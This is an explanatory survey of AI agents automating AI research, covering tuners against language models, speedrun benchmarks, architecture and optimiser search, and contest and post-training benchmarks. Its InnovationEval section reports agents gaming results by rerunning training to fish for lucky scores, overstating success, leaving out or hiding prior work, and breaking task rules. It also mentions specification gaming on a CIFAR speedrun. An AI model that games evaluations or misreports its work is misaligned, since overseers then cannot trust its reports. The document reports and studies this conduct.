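*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents offer little beyond the classical tools if they only adjust numbers within a fixed design. Ferreira and colleagues made the comparison that Karpathy's demonstration lacked. They gave nine methods the same nanochat script and 24 hours of training time on one chip, and repeated each search three times. Every trial lasted five minutes.

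The strongest classical method was TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation that samples settings where good results have been common relative to bad ones. CMA-ES, another classical method, samples settings from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that score well. The table shows the average best score across the three searches, in bits per byte. The original script scored about 0.991.

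| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

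Classical tuners clearly outperform language models at choosing numbers from a list. Qwen did worse than random search because it stayed close to the original settings. Other language-model methods explored widely but ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, even though they were given every earlier result. TPE, a classical tuner, ran out in only 11%. It keeps an explicit record of which regions of the search space work, which the language models apparently could not build from a long list of results.

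The same Qwen model did much better when it was free to edit the code, and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same freedom roughly matched the best classical tuner. The gap between Opus and the tuner was 0.0002, only about a tenth of the typical variation between repeated searches, so three searches per method cannot show which is better. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless say that Opus still falls short.

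The best method overall, which Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES suggests settings for every trial, but in 30% of trials the language model receives the suggestion and the state of the search, and may replace the suggestion. In one trial CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory. The trial set a new best score for that search. Even with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters, Centaur beat every method that worked alone, though its lead over TPE was very small. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the result was worse than CMA-ES alone.

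The comparison favoured the language models by leaving their thinking time out of the 24 hours. But they could not search for papers or use analysis tools, as a full agent can, and the classical tuners benefited from ranges that people had chosen with some knowledge of the field. The study also covers only one small task and models from early 2026. Its results suggest that an agent often does best by deciding what to vary, writing the code and running a classical tuner to find the numbers.

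### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a harder test, because people have already tuned the code heavily. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The records include new settings, kernels and network designs, so the competition covers more than hyperparameters.

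Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. An agent receives the training script behind one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent cuts it to 192, the agent has recovered 40% of the improvement. The agents could also receive hints describing the human solution as pseudocode (an outline of the program), ordinary prose or a short paper.

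The original results are now out of date. Without hints, agents based on models from early 2025 recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 46% when given all three kinds of hint. When it had to continue from its own code instead of the human record, the share it recovered fell from about 60% of the first speedup to 20% of the second and none of the third.

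Some newer models do far better on a related test. In 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous searches with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the agents had no internet access or hints and started from a tuned script that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

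These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the task, hardware and time allowed differ, and because Prime Intellect reports the best of several searches for most models. But the checks were strict. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts.

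Nearly all the models had similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method, but the stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and retuned old settings after changing something else. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Retuning matters because settings interact, so the best value for one can change when the code does. Opus 5, for example, retuned the setting that controls how long past gradients influence the learning algorithm, and the new value gave it a record. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

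The agents in these searches worked for days without human input. In an earlier experiment by Prime Intellect, however, the coding agent Claude Code kept asking for human input despite instructions not to.

Closing a gap that people have already closed is easier than beating the current record, because the improvements are known to exist and the agent may have seen similar ones in its training data. By April 2026, only four of the 77 speedrun records credited an AI agent, each jointly with a person. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human records. The agent *Aster* (2026) cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by improving kernels. Another agent, Station, raised the minimum learning rate and discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

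In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the cost of such work. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that human labour costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then started six agent searches from a record of about 86 seconds and spent more than $10,000 on them.

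The resulting horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A person spending $3,000 would cut training time by about 1.2%, so the best agent had gained roughly the same by that point. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, as their apparent gains came from lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real but modest improvements. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, but doubts that a cheaper one would have produced a larger speedup. It did not test Fable 5 or Opus 5, the two strongest models in Prime Intellect's comparison, so the horizon may well have grown since.

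### From small models to large ones

All these searches used models that take minutes or hours to train. Developers want settings for models that take weeks or months, and the best value can change as models get larger. This happened with nanochat's batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights. Karpathy had tuned it to about 0.5 million tokens on a 12-layer model, but 1 million worked better at 26 layers. Doubling the batch size and slightly shortening the training cut the time by about 5%.

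Learning rates have a similar problem. Each unit in a neural network adds up signals from the units in the layer below. If that layer becomes twice as wide and every weight still moves by the same amount, the unit adds up twice as many changes, and its output may shift twice as far. A learning rate that suited the small model can then make the large one unstable. A common remedy is to reduce the learning rate for these weights as the layers get wider.

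Five-minute tests, like the first round of successive halving, also favour the settings that learn fastest at the start, so they can rule out a larger network or a lower learning rate.

One solution is to tune a rule that sets the value for each model size, instead of a single number. After the batch-size problem, Karpathy added a formula to nanochat that calculates the batch size from the number of layers. The project accepts changes only if they work across a series of model sizes. An agent could find such rules by tuning models of several sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve would still have to extend far beyond the largest model the agent can test. The 20 changes from autoresearch still worked when moved from 12 layers to 24, but a large model such as Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

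Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use this method. He imagines a swarm of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". This is successive halving with bigger models in place of longer training, and it has the same weakness, because an idea that helps only large models will be eliminated in the first round. The method could therefore miss some of the most valuable ideas. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Some ideas that help small models do also help large ones. Muon, a learning algorithm that a person invented for the speedrun, later helped to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

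The final test on a frontier model is also too expensive to repeat. When Karpathy trained the same nanochat model seven times, its CORE score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs scored below GPT-2. A developer who could afford only one run might have accepted or rejected the settings by chance. METR notes that a change to a frontier model's pretraining may need millions of dollars of computing before its effect is clear. An agent can therefore choose a small model's settings by itself, but a company has good reason to want a person to approve the settings before it uses them in a full training run. METR expects improvements to post-training and to how finished models are run to be cheaper to check, which would let agents test more of their changes at full size.

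## Can agents design better neural networks and learning algorithms?

Researchers have tried to automate the design of neural networks and learning algorithms since around 1990. Older programs mostly chose among options that people had listed, whereas recent language-model agents write new designs as code. Testing a new design is harder than testing a kernel, because there is no trusted version whose output it should match.

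### Neural architecture search

A neural architecture search requires a search space, a search method and a way to estimate quality. The search space is the set of networks the program may consider. The search method determines which to try next, and the estimate of quality is usually a network's accuracy after a short training run. If a network has 12 layers and each can use one of five operations, the space contains 5¹², or about 244 million, networks. Testing them all on one chip, at ten minutes each, would take more than 4,600 years.

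Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote a description of each new network piece by piece. The program then trained the new network and measured its accuracy on validation data, which was kept out of training. This accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller gradually became more likely to write descriptions like those that had scored well. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images. This error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best network of a similar type, and the new design was also slightly faster. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the search used 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, or at least 400,000 GPU-hours.

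DARTS, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang introduced in 2018, reduced the cost to a few days on a single GPU. The choice between two operations is normally all or nothing, so a program cannot calculate how a slightly different choice would affect the error. DARTS turns the choice into a mixture. At each connection, the network runs every candidate operation and adds up the results in adjustable proportions:

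ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x)

Here x is the input, o(x) is the output of operation o, and αₒ is a number that controls the operation's share. The fraction in brackets makes the shares positive and ensures they add up to 1. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%.

Because the α values can change smoothly, DARTS can adjust them the same way training adjusts weights. It alternates between changing the weights to reduce error on the training data and changing the α values to reduce error on validation data. At the end, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares. In the example this removes 42% of the mixture, so the final network differs from the one DARTS tested and has to be trained again.

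These methods looked less impressive once researchers compared them with random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a random search that stopped training poor candidates early. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on an image benchmark and a language benchmark. A second version, in which the candidates shared one set of weights to save training time, did better still.

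Random search can only do this well if good designs are common in the search space. If 5% of the networks in a space are excellent, a program that picks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. People had filled the spaces with operations they already knew worked, so they had done much of the design before the search began.

The result does not hold for every search space. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared efficient search with random search on larger and harder spaces for image classification and object detection, and found realistic tasks on which efficient search gave substantial gains. A clever method therefore helps more when good designs are rare, and the only way to know whether it has helped is to run a random search in the same space.

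### Searching for learning rules

AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang and colleagues published in 2020, started with much less human design. It searched through programs built from basic mathematical operations. Each program had three initially empty parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The system made random changes to programs, tested them on small tasks and copied the ones that did best. Good programs were extremely rare, as few as one in 10¹² even for easy tasks, so random search had little chance of finding them. This evolutionary search nevertheless arrived at small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. It later added known refinements such as averaging the weights over time. Most of what AutoML-Zero found on these small tasks was already known.

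A more useful result came from starting with a good human algorithm. In 2023, Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google began a similar evolutionary search from AdamW, the most common optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and a gradient shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. After some simplification by the researchers, the search produced Lion:

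c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

In these formulas, w is a weight, g is its current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The learning rate is η, and λ controls a small pull towards zero. β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.99, control how much past gradients influence the update. Unusually, the update uses sign(c), which is 1 if c is positive and −1 if it is negative. Apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

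Chen, Liang and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computing needed to pre-train some image models to as little as a fifth. On language models, it performed about as well as Adam, a close relative of AdamW, or somewhat better. Google used it in a production system for search advertising. Lion shows that an automated search can find a short, general rule that people had missed, but it has not displaced human designs such as Muon.

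In 2025 *Nature* published a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used two loops to find it. In the inner loop, many neural networks learned to play different video games. In the outer loop, the system adjusted the rule by which they learned, so that future players would collect more reward. The rule was itself a neural network, which used a player's recent actions, predictions and rewards to calculate what the player's outputs should have been. It could also train the players to make predictions whose meaning nobody had defined in advance.

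The rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games. It also did well on games that the search had never used, and a version discovered on a wider range of games transferred better. Success on new games is stronger evidence, because a rule could win on the training games by exploiting their peculiarities. But video games give quick, clear rewards, and the rule is a neural network, which engineers cannot read as they can read Lion's three lines. Neither discovery involved a language-model agent, so they show that automated search can improve learning rules, but not what agents add.

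### Architectures written as code

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that removes the list of permitted operations. Its agents can write any code for a language model's attention layer. Standard attention compares each token with all the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Xu and colleagues asked for linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The agents started from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects what is in its memory as well as adding to it.

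Each experiment follows the same steps:

1. An agent takes one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and four others as examples. It also receives relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 research papers.
2. It explains its idea and writes the code. Other checks reject designs that repeat earlier ideas or break the rules, such as the limit on computing.
3. The system trains a small model with the new layer. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes, and a monitor stops runs at less than half of DeltaNet's speed.
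4. The system scores the model.
5. Another agent compares the result with those of similar designs, and writes down what might explain the difference for use in later experiments.

The score is

⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + J],

where σ is an S-shaped function that stops one very large improvement from dominating the total. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. A third of the score therefore depends on a model's opinion, which is a much weaker signal than a measured error. The opinion also counts for more as the search goes on, because σ flattens the differences between designs that already score well.

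Xu and colleagues took precautions against false successes. A language model learns to predict the next token, and a faulty attention layer may give it access to that token in advance. The system therefore discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. To advance, a design also had to pass a test that changed later tokens and checked that the model's calculations for earlier tokens stayed the same.

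The search used about 20,000 GPU-hours in all, and tested its designs at three sizes:

| Model size | Training text | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the checks |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | About 150 | 105 beat DeltaNet |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | See below |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art, but only on the basis of their own comparison at 340 million parameters. About three quarters of all the experiments beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so this first test seems to have been easy to pass. As with the older search spaces, good designs may have been common near the starting point. In the paper's comparison, ASI-Arch did better than OpenEvolve, a general system for evolving code, with the same language model and number of attempts. A comparison with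 random changes to DeltaNet would show more directly how much the agents' reasoning contributed.

### How large were the gains?

The five finalists were evaluated on 14 accuracy tests. The search had used eight of these to choose designs, so the other six better show whether the gains extend to tests it had not used.

| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
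| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet (human design) | 55.09% | 44.28% | 50.46% |
| Mamba2 (human design) | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| Best agent design | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |
| Average of the five agent designs | 56.53% | 45.03% | 51.60% |

ASI-Arch's best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, a human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The claim that ASI-Arch achieved nearly three times the human gain comes from these figures, but it compares the best of five finalists with a single human design. On average, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points, and by only 0.29 on the new tests.

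Differences this small can come from a handful of questions. On one of the new tests, Gated DeltaNet scored 35% and DeltaNet scored 40%. All the scores on this test fit a total of 120 questions, which would put the two models six questions apart. That gap changed the average over the 14 tests by 0.36 points, slightly more than Mamba2's whole advantage over DeltaNet. Retraining the same design from a different random start might also change its score, and the results table gives no range for this variation.

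The comparison also trained each design on the same amount of text, not for the same amount of time. The agents' designs contain extra paths for information, with gates that control how much each path is used. This makes them 18% to 32% slower to train than DeltaNet, and they need at least 42% more memory. In the time it takes to train the fastest of them, DeltaNet could train on about 21% more text, which might close some or all of the gap. On the other hand, specialists have written efficient kernels for DeltaNet, and better kernels might speed up the new designs too.

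Such results are hard to interpret because many linear-attention designs score within a point or two of one another on benchmarks, and a search that tries 1,773 variants will find some that look better partly by luck. Success at 340 million parameters rules out some of these lucky results, but it is weak evidence of how the designs would perform in models a thousand times larger. The final training runs were also short, at about 12 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 570 for ZGCM-1, the open 7.4-billion-parameter model.

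There is some evidence that the system's discoveries apply more generally. Xu and colleagues had it summarise what the 105 designs had in common and apply this to three other kinds of model with 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA is the most similar of the three to DeltaNet, and Xu and colleagues say the other two were already heavily optimised. Similarly, agents optimising kernels gained least on code that specialists had already worked on for years.

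Another language model attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the collected papers, which people had written, 38.2% to ASI-Arch's own experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the share attributed to original invention was 6.6%. These labels are rough, but they suggest that ASI-Arch mainly combined and refined known techniques. That can still be valuable, since much human research does the same. In a shorter search, a collection of notes prepared by GPT-5.5 worked about as well as the one curated by people, so people may also become less necessary for preparing the notes.

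ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 for the main search, and its discoveries did not improve either model. To turn this kind of search into self-optimisation, a developer would have to show that a new design helps at full size and then use it in a later version of the model that runs the agents.

### Data and training algorithms

The same research group extended the method to other parts of AI development in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026). The paper repeats the earlier architecture results, so it does not independently confirm them. *ASI-Evolve* reports identical scores for the finalists but lists 100 billion tokens of training text, compared with 15 billion in the first paper. The lower figure is more plausible because it implies the same amount of text per training step as in the small experiments.

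ASI-Evolve also wrote rules for cleaning training data, such as removing leftover web formatting and duplicates. A language model evaluated the rules by comparing 50 cleaned documents with the originals, which takes much less compute than training a model on each version of the data. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The average score over 18 tests was 44.13% with the cleaned data, 40.17% with the original data, and 42.42% with DCLM, the best human-curated collection in the comparison.

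Four multiple-choice tests account for nearly 90% of the gain over the original data. On all four, the model trained on the original data had done little better than guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the score rose from 27% to 46%. On TriviaQA, where the model must answer from memory without options, it rose only from 25.3% to 26.7%. The cleaned data may therefore have improved the model's handling of multiple-choice questions more than its knowledge.

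In a third experiment, ASI-Evolve looked for a better reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Its baseline was GRPO, a common method for training models to solve mathematics problems. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

R is the reward for an answer. Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Over 300 rounds, the system tried new versions on a model with 4 billion parameters, and ten of them beat GRPO. Xu and colleagues then moved promising versions to a model with 14 billion parameters. They report significant improvements for three algorithms across all the subjects they tested. The table shows results for the best of the three on four mathematics tests.

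| Test | GRPO | Best discovered algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| AMC | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9% | 51.0% |

The largest gains are on the smallest tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 11.7 points is only three or four problems. But scores also rose on the two larger tests, which makes pure luck less likely.

One of the discovered algorithms replaces the group average with pairwise comparisons. It subtracts each other answer's reward from R, passes the difference through tanh (a function that limits large values), and averages the results. This changes little when an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight answers are right, a right answer gets (6/7) × tanh(1) = 0.65 and a wrong one gets −(2/7) × tanh(1) = −0.22. Subtracting the group average gives 0.75 and −0.25. The pairwise values are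 0.87 times as large in both cases, and this factor stays the same however many of the eight answers are right.

For such rewards, the pairwise formula amounts to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a change that researchers had already published in 2025 as Dr. GRPO. The discovered algorithm has other parts, including one that randomly ignores the most influential tokens, and these may explain its gains.

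Before it started, the system had also read ten papers that improved on GRPO. Xu and colleagues compare its algorithms with the original GRPO, not with the methods in those papers. Their experiment shows that agents can beat an older human method after reading about newer ones, but it doesn't show whether the agents' algorithms improve on the newer methods.

### Can agents invent a method that people have not shown them?

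Newer agents are good at improving a network when there is a clear measure of success. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible. The best existing solution took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Fable 5 was able to improve it, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were not. As the title indicates, Fable 5 also engaged in specification gaming, meeting the literal terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose.

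The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun searches also worked on a learning algorithm, the optimiser. Prime Intellect attributes the winning improvements to changes in it, including limits on how small or large weights and updates could become. Designing a less familiar method may require different skills from refining an existing script. *InnovatorBench*, a set of AI research tasks, found that agents based on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 showed promise when the work mainly involved code, but struggled with algorithms in which small mistakes ruin the result. They were impatient, managed computing badly and relied on standard templates. Those models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

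Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested invention more directly with newer models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two agents, based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to develop a new post-training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to eight chips for about 16 days, and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

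The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people published in January 2026, too late for either model to have seen it in training. In SDPO, a model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. The same model can then use the feedback to judge which parts of its answer should have been different. Training moves the original model towards these corrected judgements, so that it does better next time without the feedback.

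Epoch measured how much of the human improvement each agent achieved:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from work outside the task's rules. When Epoch counted only the permitted part and compared the methods after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

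Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. Both agents recognised in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

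Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They do not claim to know whether the agents intended to cheat, were confused or behaved inconsistently. The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. People therefore had to check every result, and an agent that works alone for two weeks saves less labour if an expert has to reconstruct what it did.

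Epoch later tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably had the SDPO paper in their training data and showed signs of remembering it. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention the method when it described its work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change added little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but none of these agents matched the published result.

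These later tests help explain the first failure, although they no longer measure invention. If the agents had lacked only the right idea, supplying it should have brought them close to SDPO's score. The agents also had trouble making a known idea work, which may require many small decisions that a paper leaves out.

A single task cannot establish how often agents can invent useful methods. Even if agents succeeded on half of such tasks, two independent agents would both fail a quarter of the time. The human standard was also unusually high, because SDPO is a published success and the comparison leaves out failed human projects. An ordinary researcher with the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The result is also weak evidence about whether agents could design a better attention layer, because the task was to invent a post-training method.

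In this test, neither Fable 5 nor Sol could reliably respond to an open research question with either a method as good as the best recent human work or an honest report that it had failed. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse, and they plan to repeat the test with other innovations. Each new round will need a recent paper, because later models' training data may include the old answer.

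## Can agents train a model from start to finish?

Training a model from start to finish takes many more decisions than improving one part of an existing setup. An agent has to find and clean the data, choose a method, write the code, notice when a run has gone wrong and decide when to stop. The difficulty depends largely on how much of the problem people have already defined. In a machine-learning contest, the organisers supply the data and the measure of success. In post-training, the agent may receive only a raw language model and a test the model should do well on. An open research question may have no test of whether an answer is good. By late 2026 agents did well in contests and had improved quickly at post-training, but open questions remained hard.

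### Machine-learning contests

MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The contests involve images, text, tables or recorded signals. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers picked them by hand from 586 candidates. An experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours each, while 15 would take more than ten hours each.

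An agent normally has 24 hours for each contest. It trains a model and submits predictions for the test data, and a program compares its score with the human competitors' scores. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a place in the top 10% earns a bronze medal. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% is enough for bronze. The main result is the share of contests in which the agent wins a medal of any colour. In the original paper, *MLE-bench*, the best system was OpenAI's o1-preview model with a harness called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of contests.

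### Searching a tree of scripts

AIDE treats the work as a search through a tree, and many later systems have built on this idea. Each point in the tree is a complete script that trains a model and makes predictions. The search goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts several different scripts.
2. It runs each one and scores the predictions on validation data.
3. It selects a promising script from anywhere in the tree.
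4. If that script crashed, the agent debugs it. If it ran, the agent tries to improve it. The new version becomes a branch of the old one.
5. When time runs out, the agent submits the script with the best validation score.

Like AlphaEvolve's archive, the tree lets an agent abandon a line of work and go back to an earlier script.

Much depends on how the agent selects a script in step 3. A greedy search always takes the best one so far. Monte Carlo tree search also favours branches that it has rarely tried. A common version picks the branch with the highest value of

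average score + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the search has tried this branch, N is the number of tries across all the branches, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose that c is 0.1, branch A has averaged 0.80 over eight tries, and branch B has averaged 0.78 over two. The formula gives 0.854 for A and 0.887 for B, so the search tries B next. Bayesian optimisation makes a similar choice when it prefers settings whose results are still uncertain.

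*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks, and a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better when many different changes would help, and tree search when only a few would. Agents that tried a wider variety of solutions or used more computing power did not do significantly better.

The first script may matter more than the search that follows. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe a system from Google and Johns Hopkins University that studies the task before it writes a full solution. It examines the data and the hardware, lists the problems most likely to limit the score, and looks for remedies in published research. It gives each remedy a confidence between 0 and 1, then tests the remedies one at a time in order of

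priority = confidence / (earlier attempts on the same problem + 1).

A remedy with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of 0.2 if the agent has already tried to fix the problem three times. A remedy with a confidence of 0.5 for a problem the agent hasn't tried to fix would come first. After these experiments, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search to adjust settings and combine models.

Chen, Peng and colleagues tested this approach against an ordinary coding loop that used the same language models and tools. On the 22 easiest contests, Pro² Agent's first complete script was good enough for a medal 57.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the ordinary loop. After five scripts, the ordinary loop reached 30.3%.

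### What the medals measure

By February 2026 the best medal rate on the full set of 75 contests had risen to 64.4%, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* (2026). A later system, AIBuildAI-2, reached 70.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. Pro² Agent matched that with 24 hours per contest and reached 76.0% with 48, even though a fairly small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote all its code. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* lists a slightly higher 77.8% for Disarray, which combines several models. Chen, Peng and colleagues exclude systems that received feedback from the test data from their comparison. They also leave out Disarray, but it is unclear whether this is for the same reason.

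Pro² Agent's scores come from one run at each time limit, although OpenAI recommends at least three in the *MLE-bench* repository. The system won 53 medals in the 24-hour run and 57 in the 48-hour run, and luck could account for some of the difference. However, ScienceFlow's results suggest that luck plays a fairly small part. That system averaged 70.2% over three runs, or 158 medals in 225 attempts. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), those medals came from 54 contests. Winning all 54 every time would have earned 162 medals, so the system missed only four. It never won a medal in the other 21 contests, which suggests that more attempts alone would not be enough to win medals in them.

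Medals are also a crude measure of quality. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a contest to recognise cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams scored a perfect 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. The ranking of two systems can depend on whether all medals or only golds are counted. Pro² Agent, in its longer run, won more medals overall than an older system, MARS+, but won gold in 25% of contests, compared with 34% for MARS+.

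Success on MLE-bench is strong evidence that agents can build a working model without help when people have supplied the data and the scoring method. It is weaker evidence of self-optimisation, because a winning entry need not contain anything that helps train the next language model. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that agents win such contests by preparing the data well and combining several models, while using a standard learning algorithm that they never edit.

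### Post-training a language model

Post-training produces a language model, so an agent that does it well could help to make its own successor. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can post-train four small base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions reliably: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The last part of each name gives the number of parameters in billions. In each task, the agent has to raise one model's score on one of seven tests, which makes 28 combinations.

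The agent has ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access. It receives no training data, settings or starter code. It may not train on the test questions, change the evaluator or start from any other model. It may run the evaluator on its own models at any time.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python programs. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. Opus found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove test problems, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, replaced a missing file that had stopped the evaluation, and scored 28.7% on the test. It trained on 30,000 examples in the time left and finished with 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, excluding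 the cost of the chip. Google's own post-trained version of Gemma scores 69.5% on the same test.

Most agents used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and spent their time on the data and the settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. All the agents relied on methods that people had already published.

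The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their makers scored 51.1%. Newer agents have come much closer to the makers. The table shows how much of the gap each has closed, calculated as

(agent's score − base score) / (makers' score − base score).

| Agent | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
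| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 5% |
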